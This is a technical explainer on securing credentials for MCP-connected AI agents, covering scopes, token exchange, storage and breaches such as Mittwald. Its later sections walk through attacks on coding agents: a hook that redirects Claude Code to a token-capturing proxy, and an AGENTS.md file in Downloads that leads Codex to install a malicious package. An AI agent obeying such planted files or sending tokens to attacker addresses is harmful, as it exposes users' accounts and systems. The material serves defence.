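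Narrow tokens reduce the expected loss from a theft, but they don't make theft less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five servers has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year. With either broad or narrow tokens, the chance that at least one server is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The expected loss with the broad token is 0.096 × 15, or about 1.44 permissions a year. With five narrow tokens, it is 0.02 × 7, or 0.14, roughly a tenth as much.

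The advantage shrinks if the thief breaks into the user's machine, where the host may store all five tokens together. The thief then gets seven permissions instead of 15 across all five services.

### Letting a company's identity provider decide

Many companies already have an identity provider, the central service through which employees log in to their work applications. On 18 June, Carleton (2026) announced that the MCP extension Enterprise-Managed Authorization was stable. The extension lets an administrator decide centrally which MCP servers each employee's client can use.

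When the employee logs in to the host, the client obtains a signed statement from the identity provider, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). The client exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server, without opening an approval page. Atlassian, which operates one of the supported servers, says the statement is for one authorization server, which still controls the access tokens it issues.

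These connections have no authorization code for an outsider to intercept, and employees can't connect a personal account by mistake. When someone changes department or leaves, the administrator can update their access in one place. However, if the MCP server's operator also keeps the ordinary browser sign-in, attackers can still send employees login links for it.

The extension doesn't necessarily produce narrow tokens. By default, an employee's access follows their existing groups and roles, so a sales manager who is allowed to delete customer records could have an agent that can delete them too. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the identity provider can also map scopes, and an administrator could use this to cap an agent's access. A mistake in that mapping would affect every employee it covers, and none of them would see an approval page that might reveal it.

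Okta was the only identity provider supported at launch. Claude and Visual Studio Code support the extension, and so do servers from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS later added Datadog, Notion and Slack to the list. The extension is off by default, and the identity provider, client and authorization server must all support it. Ngiam, writing for the MCP gateway company MintMCP, notes that the IETF is still standardising the ID-JAG.

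### Research on the smallest set of permissions

A developer who wants to grant only what a task needs first has to work out what that is. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Their system reads a service's documentation to learn which API methods each scope allows. When the agent submits its plan, a solver chooses the set of scopes S that minimises

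Σ cost(s), summed over every scope s in S

so that at least one chosen scope allows each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. The user then approves any new scopes once, for the session or permanently.

The right scope isn't obvious even within one service. For 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar, more than one scope would work. In tests on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, the system added 1–6% to the running time. When language models chose the scopes instead, the proprietary models found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests and the open models for 20–34%.

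The solver also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more than their advertised functions needed:

| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested scopes | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
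| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors could change and delete items, although the interface listed only read access. The connectors may have changed since.

MiniScope calculates the minimum permissions for whatever plan the agent submits. If a malicious email leads the agent to add a deletion, MiniScope includes the scope for it, and the user has to notice the permission request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the user for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

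There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables. About 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and 3% of Google tasks had at least two minimal grants that were sufficient, neither of which contained the other. For example, to read project information in Google's BigQuery database, an agent can use a scope that covers 286 methods but includes writing, or a read-only scope that covers 565. MiniScope's cost formula would select the one that can write. A company worried about data leaks might prefer that scope because it covers fewer methods, while one worried about sabotage should choose the read-only scope.

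Newer models do better at recognising a minimal grant. In Xu's test, six frontier models chose from lists of sufficient grants and picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, put the decision in the authorization server. A trusted proxy records the user's original request before the agent sees it. When the agent asks for access to a tool, a language model at the authorization server judges whether the task needs that tool. The team built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 real MCP servers with 352 tools, and mixed appropriate requests with inappropriate ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy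 fell as tasks grew:

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Approvals that were correct | Needed tools that were approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 81% | 57% |

The judge considers each tool separately, and one wrong refusal can block the whole task. If the refusals were independent, a three-tool task would get all the tools it needs only 19% of the time (0.57³) and fall short the other 81%. The paper reports a similar false negative rate for this combined effect, 78%. The judge did better on a public dataset whose tasks spell out their steps, approving 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks.

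GPT-4o is now an old model, so these error rates probably overstate the problem. But a judge that wrongly approves some requests is still a poor substitute for a fixed limit on access, though it can narrow access further within that limit. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) instead trains the main agent to give each sub-agent narrower access. In its case study on satellite images of a disputed boundary, the trained model restricted the tools and files of three sub-agents, and they still completed the task.

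### Are scopes too coarse?

If the customer database holds 50,000 records and a task concerns one of them, the tool's read-only token still gives access to all 50,000. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the general objection that a scope permits a kind of action, even when the user's request implies a particular action on a particular object. For instance, a scope that permits sending email usually doesn't limit the recipients.

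The paper proposes PAuth, a system that derives the exact operations from the user's request and puts them in signed permissions. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could lead such a system to grant more than the user intended.

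OAuth has a more precise format of its own, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), which can describe one record:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "customer_record",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "48213"
}]
```

MCP's list of standards doesn't include this format, and the service must be able to interpret and enforce the details. The IETF draft *OAuth Mission* (2026) adds that neither a scope nor an entry in this format records which task it serves or when that task ends.

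More precise permissions also mean more decisions for the user. Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly broad because people who have to approve every record may start approving everything without reading.

The objection is correct about single records, but many of the proposed remedies don't help against credential theft. If the host checks each call but the token remains broad, a thief can avoid the check by sending the token directly to the service. A finer limit works against a thief only if the service that accepts the token enforces it.

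Most developers can already get part of this protection by limiting the account instead of the scope. If the customer tool signs in with its own account, which can access only the 500 customers in one region, a stolen token exposes 1% of the database. A read-only scope then prevents the thief from changing or deleting those records.

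## How a server should hold credentials for other services

When an agent reads a customer record through an MCP server, the record is often stored in another company's service. The client presents one credential to the MCP server, and the server presents a second one to the outside service. Most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested worked this way. A busy server may hold credentials to outside services for thousands of users, so someone who breaks into it can steal far more than they could from one user's computer.

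Some companies concentrate the risk further by hosting many servers in one place. GitGuardian gives the example of Smithery.ai, an early MCP registry that hosts servers users would otherwise run themselves, and warns that this can make an incident at the host much more serious.

### Why the server must not forward the client's token

A call from the agent to an outside service uses two tokens:

```
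MCP client  -- token A -->  MCP server  -- token B -->  outside service
```

The MCP server and the outside service each need their own token. A developer could avoid one sign-in by forwarding the MCP server's token to the outside service, which is called token passthrough. Revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol specification forbids this.

Passthrough works only if the MCP server and the outside service accept the same token. Anyone who steals that token can call the outside service directly, avoiding the MCP server's rate limits, input checks and logs. An unrelated application that holds a token for the outside service could also use it at the MCP server. Because the outside service receives the client's token on every request, its logs may not show which requests came through the MCP server, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

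Some software comes close to passthrough for practical reasons. Rucio, which physicists use to manage large datasets, has its own login procedure that ordinary MCP clients can't follow. rucio-mcp's *Rucio OAuth Bridge Architecture* describes a server that completes this procedure for the user and returns the resulting Rucio session token to the client as its MCP access token. This lets the client sign in normally, but the token it holds presumably also works at Rucio itself. Keeping the Rucio token on the server and giving the client a separate token would avoid this.

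### Ways to obtain the second token

The specification lets an MCP server act as an OAuth client of the outside service but leaves the method to the implementer.

With a separate consent, the user signs in twice, once to the MCP server and once to the outside service. The outside service then gives the MCP server an access token and usually a refresh token. This works with almost any service that supports OAuth. If the MCP server uses a shared client ID, it also needs the per-client consent page described earlier, to prevent attacks that skip the user's consent.

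The main drawback is that the server has to store a refresh token for each user. An open-source MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing system, shows how to limit which credentials are in use at any time. In cbcoutinho's *token_broker.py*, clients present tokens with the audience `mcp-server`, and the server uses its stored refresh tokens to get separate tokens with the audience `nextcloud`. It caches the Nextcloud tokens for five minutes and regularly replaces the refresh tokens. Glama's *ADR-004* explains that the server also uses the stored refresh tokens for background work, when the user may not be present.

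Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, needs no second approval page. The MCP server sends token A to an authorization server and requests a token for the outside service. With line breaks added and the usual encoding left out, the request looks like this:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.net
Authorization: Basic <the MCP server's own credentials>
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

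grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<token A>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://crm.example.com/api
&scope=customers:read
```

The authorization server uses token A only as evidence of who the user is, so this isn't passthrough. It checks whether the MCP server may act for that user and, if so, issues token B. It can also add an `act` field that names the MCP server, so the outside service can record both the user and the server that made the call.

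Token exchange leaves less for an attacker to steal, since the server can discard token B after the task and request another when the user returns. But the outside service has to trust an authorization server that accepts token A. Such trust is common within one company but rare between unrelated ones. A job that runs while the user is away has no current token A to exchange, so it needs a stored refresh token or a service account.

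A service account belongs to the MCP server itself. Every user's requests reach the outside service under the same account, so the MCP server has to control which records each user may see. If that control fails, a junior employee could read the whole database. A service account suits data that every user may see, such as a product manual, and should then have read access only.

| Method | Whose rights apply | What an intruder in the MCP server gets |
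|---|---|---|
| Separate consent | The user's, within the scopes the user approved | The refresh tokens of every connected user, including those who are away |
| Token exchange | The user's, within limits set by the authorization server | The tokens of users who are active during the intrusion, and the server's own credentials |
| Service account | The account's, for every user | One credential for everything the account can reach |

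A breach at Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, shows how much an intruder can reach through machine accounts with broad permissions. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports that an MCP server in the company's development environment required no authentication and had administrator rights over a cluster of machines. The attacker later used compromised machine identities to reach parts of production and a VPN key to connect to the database network. The attacker queried a production database that held customer names and email addresses. Requiring authentication would have blocked this way in, and an account with fewer permissions would have limited what the attacker could reach through the server.

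The specification also doesn't require token B to be as narrow as token A. A user may approve `documents:read` for the client while the server holds a token that can delete every document. The client's approval page won't show this, so the operator has to compare the two sets of permissions.

### How to ask the user for a credential

In the middle of a task, a server may need a credential for the outside service and not have one. If the tool prompts the user to enter an API key in the chat, the key passes through the client and the model and may stay in the conversation history.

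An MCP server requests information from the user through a procedure called elicitation. In form mode, the client displays a form and returns the answers to the server. In URL mode, added in revision 2025-11-25, the server supplies a web address and the user completes the step in a browser. A server MUST NOT use form mode for passwords, API keys or tokens and MUST use URL mode instead. Revision 2026-07-28 keeps this rule.

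For a document server that needs access to a user's cloud storage, the procedure is:

1. The agent calls a tool. The server finds no storage credential for this user and replies with a short explanation and an address on its own site, such as `https://files.example.com/connect/7f3a`.
2. The client shows the user the full address and asks permission to open it. It must not fetch the page in advance.
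3. The client opens the page in a browser where neither the client nor the model can read what the user types.
4. The server checks that the person in the browser is the user who made the tool call.
5. The server forwards the browser to the storage provider's login page. If the provider offers only API keys, the server shows a form for the key instead.
6. The server stores the new credential under that user's account. The client sends the tool call again and receives only the result.

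Step 4 prevents an attack on honest servers. An attacker with an account on the document server could start this procedure and send the address to a victim. If the victim then signed in to the storage provider, the server would attach the victim's storage to the attacker's account, and the attacker's agent could read it. The server should therefore require a login on its own page and check that the user's ID matches the one in the client's access token. For the same reason, the address itself must not log anyone in.

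When a client doesn't support URL mode, the server should direct the user to its ordinary settings page to connect the account before trying again. It should not ask for the key in the chat.

URL mode keeps the secret from the client and the model, but a dishonest server operator can still keep a copy of an API key entered this way. Logging in at the provider is safer because the operator receives a limited-scope token that the user can revoke.

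### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald is a German web host whose customers are mainly agencies that run websites for other businesses. Its MCP server, whose README lists 116 tools, let customers manage their hosting through an AI assistant. In October 2026 an attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens.

The company's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a report on 7 November. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarises it day by day, and KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) continues the account to 13 November:

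| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests the flaw |
| From 23 October | The attacker behaves like an ordinary customer, registers test accounts and tries simple injection attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account and switches off the MCP server |
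| 5 November | Mittwald blocks affected projects, closes its control panel, mStudio, and cuts off SSH, the customers' command-line access |
| 6 November | Mittwald finishes examining 56 compromised projects and finds no others |
| 7 November | mStudio and SSH return, and Mittwald adds passkeys for logging in |
| Night before 12 November | Attackers exploit a flaw in the company's website, and Mittwald shuts down mStudio and SSH again |
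| 13 November | Services return, but the MCP server stays offline |

The attacker was inside for eight days before Mittwald noticed. In *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, Martin (2026) reported for The Record that Meyer suspected the attacker used AI tools because only seconds passed between some steps. Mittwald gave no other evidence, and ordinary scripts can be just as fast.

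The attacker obtained no passwords, but each session token gave access to mStudio with its owner's full rights, including every project that customer could reach. For an agency, that could mean all its clients' websites. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt* reports signs in some projects that the attacker had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes. Mittwald found no customer data published online.

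After the second attack, Mittwald said it had found no evidence of access to its internal systems. As of 13 November, it still hadn't disclosed what the flaw in the MCP server was, or whether it was in the company's own code or in an MCP library. It had promised to publish a detailed account that week but had not yet done so.

The theft is hard to reconcile with Mittwald's setup guide. Mittwald told customers that tools would get only the permissions they needed, that access tokens lasted about an hour and that a stolen token would have limited impact. The guide's default scopes were read-only. The stolen session tokens may have been separate from these OAuth tokens, or mStudio may not have enforced the scopes.

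An earlier version of the server's README describes a risky design, although nobody has linked it to the breach. Mittwald wrote that the tokens its sign-in service issued to MCP clients, which were JWTs, contained the customer's Mittwald tokens "verbatim". Signing a JWT doesn't hide its contents, so unless the operator also encrypts it, anyone who copies it can read the Mittwald token inside and use it without the MCP server.

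### What would have limited the damage

Narrower tokens would probably have helped most. If an agency has 30 client projects and its assistant works on one of them, a token limited to that project exposes one site instead of 30. A read-only token would have kept the attacker from changing anything, including adding SSH keys. Both limits work only if Mittwald's systems enforce them. Restricting the tokens' audience would also have helped if mStudio had refused tokens meant for the MCP tools.

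Mittwald might also have noticed the theft sooner by checking where requests using the tokens came from. If only the MCP server normally uses a certain kind of token, a request with such a token from any other machine is suspicious, and the receiving service can refuse it. This check wouldn't stop an attacker who sends requests through the compromised server.

How much encrypted storage would have helped depends on the flaw, which has not been disclosed. Encryption with a separate key could have made tokens read out of a database useless to the attacker. However, an attacker who controlled the running server could have read each token as the server decrypted it.

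Two-factor login and passkeys, which Mittwald now recommends, would not have stopped the stolen tokens from working, because a session token shows that the user has already logged in. PKCE and the client's issuer checks would not have helped either, since the customers had signed in to the right service. A one-hour token lifetime also gives little protection against an intruder who stays for eight days.

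Mittwald revoked all the tokens, but any SSH user an attacker might have created with them would still work, as would any database password copied from a project. Mittwald therefore told everyone who had used the MCP server after 27 October to assume a compromise, look for unknown SSH users and keys, and replace the credentials stored in their projects.

### Storage rules for the operator

**Encrypt each user's tokens under a separate key.** For a user u, the server creates a key kᵤ and stores two values:

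c = Encrypt(kᵤ, token)

w = Encrypt(K, kᵤ)

The server should encrypt each user's token with a key specific to that user, then encrypt that key with a master key that stays inside a key-management service. To use a token, the server sends the encrypted user key to the service, gets the decrypted key back and uses it to decrypt the token. A thief who copies the database or a backup gets only the encrypted tokens and encrypted user keys. The server should also bind the user's ID to each encrypted value, so that a token moved into another user's record will not decrypt.

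**A server should keep its master key, K, away from the database.** If K sits in a configuration file on the same machine as the database, one break-in exposes both. If a separate service holds K, an intruder who controls the server must still request the users' keys one at a time. If a server has 2,000 connected users and 150 are active on a normal day, a sudden run of 2,000 requests should trigger an alarm, and a rate limit can slow the theft.

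**A server should keep tokens out of its logs.** Encrypting a stored token does not protect it if the server also writes it to a log in plain text. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41495* describes this flaw in n8n-MCP, a server that gives AI assistants information about the n8n automation tool. Before version 2.47.11, n8n-MCP logged incoming HTTP request details whether or not authentication succeeded, which could reveal bearer tokens and individual customers' API keys to anyone who could read the logs. PolicyLayer lists a similar flaw in Splunk's MCP server (CVE-2026-20205), which wrote session tokens in clear text to an internal index.

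The safest approach is to log only approved fields, because a filter that removes the `Authorization` header will miss a custom one such as `x-n8n-key`. The operator should also check crash reports and command lines for credentials. Mittwald's earlier README shows the server passing each customer's token to a command-line program as an argument, which other processes on the same machine can often read. To test for leaks, the operator can make a call with a dummy token and search every log for it.

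**The server should tie each session to the user who opened it.** CVE-2026-52869 concerns a failure to do this. In this kind of flaw, the server checks that a request has a valid token, then finds the session by its ID without checking that the token and the session belong to the same user. A legitimate user who learns another user's session ID can then act in that session, with whatever outside credentials it holds. The server should record the user's ID when a session begins and compare it with the token on every request.

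Revision 2026-07-28 removed the protocol's session ID, but a server can still mix up its users. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16498* (2026) describes a flaw in terraform-mcp-server, which lets agents manage cloud infrastructure. In stateless mode, versions before 1.1.0 could run later users' tool calls with an earlier user's token. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0. To prevent such mix-ups, a server should look up the user's credential for the outside service on each request, using the user ID from the token it checked for that request. Auditors can test this by having two users with different data call the same tool at the same time.

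Operators should delete grants that nobody uses, after perhaps 30 days without use. Mittwald's users had to approve access again only if a refresh failed or someone revoked the consent, according to its *OAuth Consent and Refresh Behavior*. This is convenient, but a connection that someone tried once may stay open for months. Before deleting a grant, the server should revoke the token at the outside service, because any stolen copy would otherwise keep working.

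Users also need accurate instructions for revoking access. Mittwald's setup guide said that removing the server from an AI tool's configuration revoked access immediately, but this normally removes only the tool's copy of the token. The README correctly told operators to revoke access in mStudio.

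## How to store credentials on the user's machine

A user's own machine may hold credentials for every service that the user has connected. The host and its local servers can leave them in several places:

- **Configuration files.** These often contain API keys for local servers and fixed login headers for remote ones.
- **Environment variables.** A user who needs a variable in every session usually adds it to a shell profile such as `~/.bashrc`, so the secret ends up in a plain file anyway.
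- **Token caches.** After an OAuth sign-in, the host saves the access and refresh tokens so that the user doesn't have to sign in after every restart.
- **Logs and chat histories.** A key that the user pastes into a chat, or that a tool includes in its output, may stay on disk. Claude Code saves long tool results under `~/.claude/projects/`, according to Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists a `history.jsonl` file among the data that Codex, its coding agent, may keep.

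Claude Code reads a project's MCP servers from `.mcp.json`, which teams are meant to share through version control. If a developer commits a real token in that file, everyone who clones the repository gets a copy, and the token stays in the repository's history even if the developer later deletes it from the file.

### Plaintext storage, then and now

In April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that many MCP tools kept long-lived API keys in unencrypted files. It saw this with official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. On macOS, file permissions let any user read Claude Desktop's configuration file and the conversation logs of two coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf.

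A community-made server for Figma, a design tool, saved the user's token to a file that, on some machines, other users could also change. An attacker could replace the token with one for their own account, and the victim might then save confidential designs to that account.

A year later, Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) surveyed 14 AI tools and listed the Claude Desktop and Cursor problems again. In one example, a single configuration file holds credentials for GitHub, Azure, Slack and a database, so a thief who read it could get them all. Netwrix also cites a Trend Micro finding that 48% of 19,402 MCP server implementations recommend storing credentials in plaintext. That is a count of recommendations, so it doesn't support Netwrix's later statement that almost half of MCP servers store credentials this way.

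The main hosts now protect some credentials and leave others in plain text:

| Host | In an encrypted store | In plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Login and MCP tokens on macOS | The same tokens on Linux and Windows; any key typed into the configuration |
| Codex | MCP tokens, if the system has a keyring | Its own login, by default; MCP tokens if there is no keyring |
| GitHub Copilot | Its login | Its login on Linux systems without a keyring |
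| Claude Desktop | Its login on macOS | Keys for MCP servers |
| Cline, a VS Code extension | Keys for AI models | Keys for MCP servers |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code normally stores credentials in the Keychain on macOS. On Linux, it stores them in `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, which only the user's account can read. On Windows, it uses a similar file protected by the permissions of the user's profile folder. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* confirmed the Linux behavior by signing in to several MCP servers with version 2.1.257 and finding their access tokens in the file. SecretSpec makes a competing tool for storing secrets, but its result matches Anthropic's documentation.

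Codex lets the user choose where to store credentials. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* sets storage for MCP tokens to `auto`, which uses the keyring if one is available, and storage for Codex's own login to `file`. A user can change both to `keyring`.

Following a setup guide can undo these protections. DomainTools' *OAuth authentication* tells Gemini CLI users to paste a client secret into `~/.gemini/settings.json`. Claude Code instead reads the secret from a masked prompt and stores it in the Keychain or its credentials file.

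### What each kind of storage stops

The table compares how well each storage method protects credentials from another ordinary user of the same machine, someone with a stolen backup, and malware running under the victim's account.

| Storage | Another user | Stolen backup | Malware under the same account | Setup | Unattended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Often exposed | Exposed | Exposed | None | Works |
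| File with restricted permissions | Stopped | Exposed, unless the backup is encrypted | Exposed | One command | Works |
| Operating system keychain | Stopped | Stopped, unless the thief can unlock the keychain | Sometimes slowed by a prompt | Easy, if the host supports it | May fail when the keychain is locked |
| Hardware-backed key | Stopped | Stopped | Can use the key but can't copy it | The service must support keys | Works, unless the key needs a touch or PIN |
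| Remote secret manager | Stopped, if the machine's login to it is safe | Stopped, on the same condition | Can request whatever the user can | The most work | Needs a network and a login for the machine |

Restricted permissions mean mode `0600` on Linux and macOS, which lets only the owner read or change the file. They don't help if a flaw in another program the user runs lets an attacker read files, because that program already has the owner's rights. A keychain does help in that case, because it encrypts the credentials on disk.

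File permissions can also change between systems. Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) lets a developer run Linux programs on Windows. Netwrix found that a credentials file on the Windows side appears in WSL with mode `0777`, which gives every Linux user and process access to it.

Sources disagree about how well a keychain resists malware. According to a comment in Codex's source code, in OpenAI's *[MCP] Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store (#4857)*, only Codex can read its entry unless the user grants access. Netwrix says any program running as the user can access the encryption key that VS Code keeps in the keychain. The protection depends largely on the operating system. The macOS Keychain can prompt the user before another program reads an entry, while the usual stores on Windows and Linux generally release entries to any program in an unlocked session. A keychain is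 therefore not a reliable defense against malware.

VS Code has the same limit. It encrypts its extensions' secrets but doesn't isolate the extensions from one another, so a malicious extension can read the secrets that others have stored.

A hardware-backed key stays inside a security chip, which signs data on request. This kind of key suits a client that proves its identity with a private key or uses DPoP, described earlier. The chip can't fully protect an ordinary bearer token, because it must release the token before the client can send it, and malware can copy the token at that point.

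With a remote secret manager, the machine fetches each secret when needed. Malware on the machine can fetch secrets too, but the manager can log each request, and the owner can revoke the machine's access from one place. Model Context Protocol recommends a secret manager for the client secrets of machine-to-machine applications.

### The cost for jobs that run alone

A keychain normally unlocks when the user logs in to the desktop, so it may still be locked when a scheduled job or remote session tries to read it. oldeucryptoboi describes this problem with Claude Code on a Mac reached over SSH. They also found that one build of Claude Code had written an empty Keychain entry.

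If Claude Code can't save a login to the macOS Keychain, it stores the login in the same kind of restricted file it uses on Linux. Claude Code can then keep running, but a Mac user may believe the login is encrypted when it isn't.

For unattended work, a short-lived credential is better than a permanent key in a file. Claude Code's `headersHelper` setting specifies a command that produces the login header for a remote MCP server each time the client connects, so a script can fetch a fresh token from a secret manager. The script still has to log in to the secret manager. On a cloud machine, it can usually do this with a machine identity supplied by the provider, which avoids storing another password.

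The token that Claude Code's `setup-token` command creates for automated builds is much riskier. According to Netwrix, it lasts a year and works from any machine.

### How a local server gets its secret

A local MCP server reads its key from the environment variables that the host passes to it. If the host passes all of its own environment variables, the server also receives every other tool's key stored there.

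Suppose a developer's shell contains a key for each of the five tools in the earlier example. The configuration for the code host's server names no variables:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "code-host": { "command": "code-host-mcp" }
  }
}
```

In a host that passes on everything, the server starts with these variables:

```
HOME  PATH  CODE_HOST_TOKEN  DOCUMENTS_TOKEN  MAIL_TOKEN
CALENDAR_TOKEN  CRM_PASSWORD
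```

Codex has an allowlist for this, which OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* calls `env_vars`. The equivalent entry forwards one secret:

```
[mcp_servers.code_host]
command = "code-host-mcp"
env_vars = ["CODE_HOST_TOKEN"]
```

The server now receives `CODE_HOST_TOKEN` and a few ordinary variables such as `PATH`. A malicious update to its package could still steal that token, but would not find the other four in its environment. The update could search for them on disk, so a server also needs a sandbox.

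Many hosts set a server's environment variables in an `env` block in their config file. Netwrix recommends writing a reference there, such as `"GITHUB_TOKEN": "${GITHUB_TOKEN}"`, instead of the token itself. This keeps the token out of the file, but the server may still receive other variables from the host, so the developer must check which ones the host passes on. If the host has no allowlist for these variables, a short launcher script can clear the environment, fetch one secret from the keychain and start the server.

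The `env` section of a Claude Code settings file is a poor place for an API key, because the shell commands that the agent runs can read it. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code loads the values in that section into its own environment, and its subprocesses inherit them.

OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a separate Codex policy for shell commands. The policy can filter out variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, or keep only the variables on a list. The list is safer because the name filter would miss `CRM_PASSWORD`.

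Environment variables can also change how a program starts. In OpenClaw, an AI agent, a malicious workspace could make a local MCP server run the attacker's code by setting variables such as `NODE_OPTIONS` or `LD_PRELOAD`. OSV's *CVE-2026-44995* (2026) lists versions before 2026.4.20 as affected. A host should therefore control which variables a project can set, as well as which secrets it can read.

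### Why server addresses need protection

Encrypting a token on disk does not prevent the client from sending it to the wrong server. When the client connects, it decrypts the token and sends it to whatever address the configuration contains.

A malicious repository could include a `.mcp.json` file that names the attacker's server and puts `${ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN}` in a header, which would send the user's token to the attacker. Claude Code prevents this for remote servers by treating that variable and a set of other known credentials as empty. It still expands variables with general names, such as `API_KEY`, so the protection doesn't cover every secret.

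The user must also approve servers from a project's file, and a cloned repository can't approve its own servers. Claude Code can't show the approval prompt in a non-interactive run (`claude -p`), so it loads the project's servers without asking. An automated job that opens outside code should block or exclude the project's servers.

Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) demonstrated an attack in which the server was honest and the change happened on the user's machine:

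1. The developer installs a malicious package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. A script in the package runs during installation.
2. The script edits `~/.claude.json`, the file that holds Claude Code's server addresses and its record of trusted folders. It marks folders where developers often keep projects as already trusted.
3. The developer copies a repository into one of those folders and opens it. Claude Code runs the repository's startup command, or hook, without a prompt.
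4. The hook replaces the address of Atlassian's MCP server with that of a proxy on the same machine, which the attacker controls.
5. Claude Code connects through the proxy, which forwards the traffic to Atlassian and records the access token.

The connection works for the user, and Atlassian receives a valid login. The hook runs at every start, so it undoes any correction to the address. If the user replaces the token before removing the hook and correcting the address, the proxy captures the new token too.

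The client's issuer checks don't prevent this. The proxy can pass on Atlassian's real metadata, and the user can log in at the real service. The client then sends the token to the proxy with every request, because it treats the proxy as the MCP server. Requiring HTTPS might not help either, because clients often exempt connections to the local machine.

Mitiga says the tokens are in plain text in `~/.claude.json`, which conflicts with Anthropic's documentation and SecretSpec's test. The attack works either way, because the proxy captures the token in transit. Anthropic says Claude Code now stores each sign-in by server address. If the address changes, Claude Code should therefore ask for a new sign-in instead of sending the old token, and that unexpected login request may be the user's only warning.

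Grafana's *Keychain credential storage* describes gcx, a command-line tool whose configuration file contains only a reference to a secret in the keychain. The reference is valid for one configuration file and one destination, so an attacker who copies the file can't use the reference elsewhere. This should also stop an attacker from redirecting a stored key by editing the destination address, but not from capturing a new login.

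A company can store approved server addresses where ordinary programs can't change them. In Claude Code, an administrator can deploy managed settings that restrict connections to approved URLs and supply server definitions that take priority over the user's. The list of approved URLs should leave out local proxies. Limits in the user's own settings, such as `oauth.scopes`, which fixes the permissions Claude Code requests, are weaker here because malware can edit them along with the server address.

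### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Mitiga's attack starts with code that the developer installs. In October 2026, researchers found an attack that starts with a text file.

Coding agents read instructions from files in the folder where they start, often from one called `AGENTS.md`. On 22 October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction to install `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The company's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

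The researchers then ran the original file with Codex on an isolated virtual machine, and Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. The file makes the agent rewrite its own configuration, after which the agent can install malware or hand over its login token. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts.

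A browser can save a file to Downloads without a click, and the website chooses the file's name and contents. Operating systems normally warn users before running a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that warning. Forever Security showed that a website could plant the file this way, but could not establish how it had reached the customer's machine in the live case. David (2026) also stresses this uncertainty in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*.

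About half of Forever Security's customers had run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. One security company's customers may not represent all developers, but the figure suggests that the habit is common.

The host's own login needs at least as much protection as the tool credentials. Someone who signs in to Claude Code with a claude.ai account automatically gets the tools connected to that account, so a thief with the login token may be able to use those tools without stealing their separate tokens.

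### What the vendors accept as a flaw

Mitiga reported its attack to Anthropic on 10 April 2026. Two days later, Anthropic classified it as out of scope because the attack depends on the user's initial consent. Mitiga accepts that the decision is defensible, since an attacker who can already run code on a machine can do many other things. But it objects that this attack lasts longer than an ordinary theft and keeps collecting new tokens.

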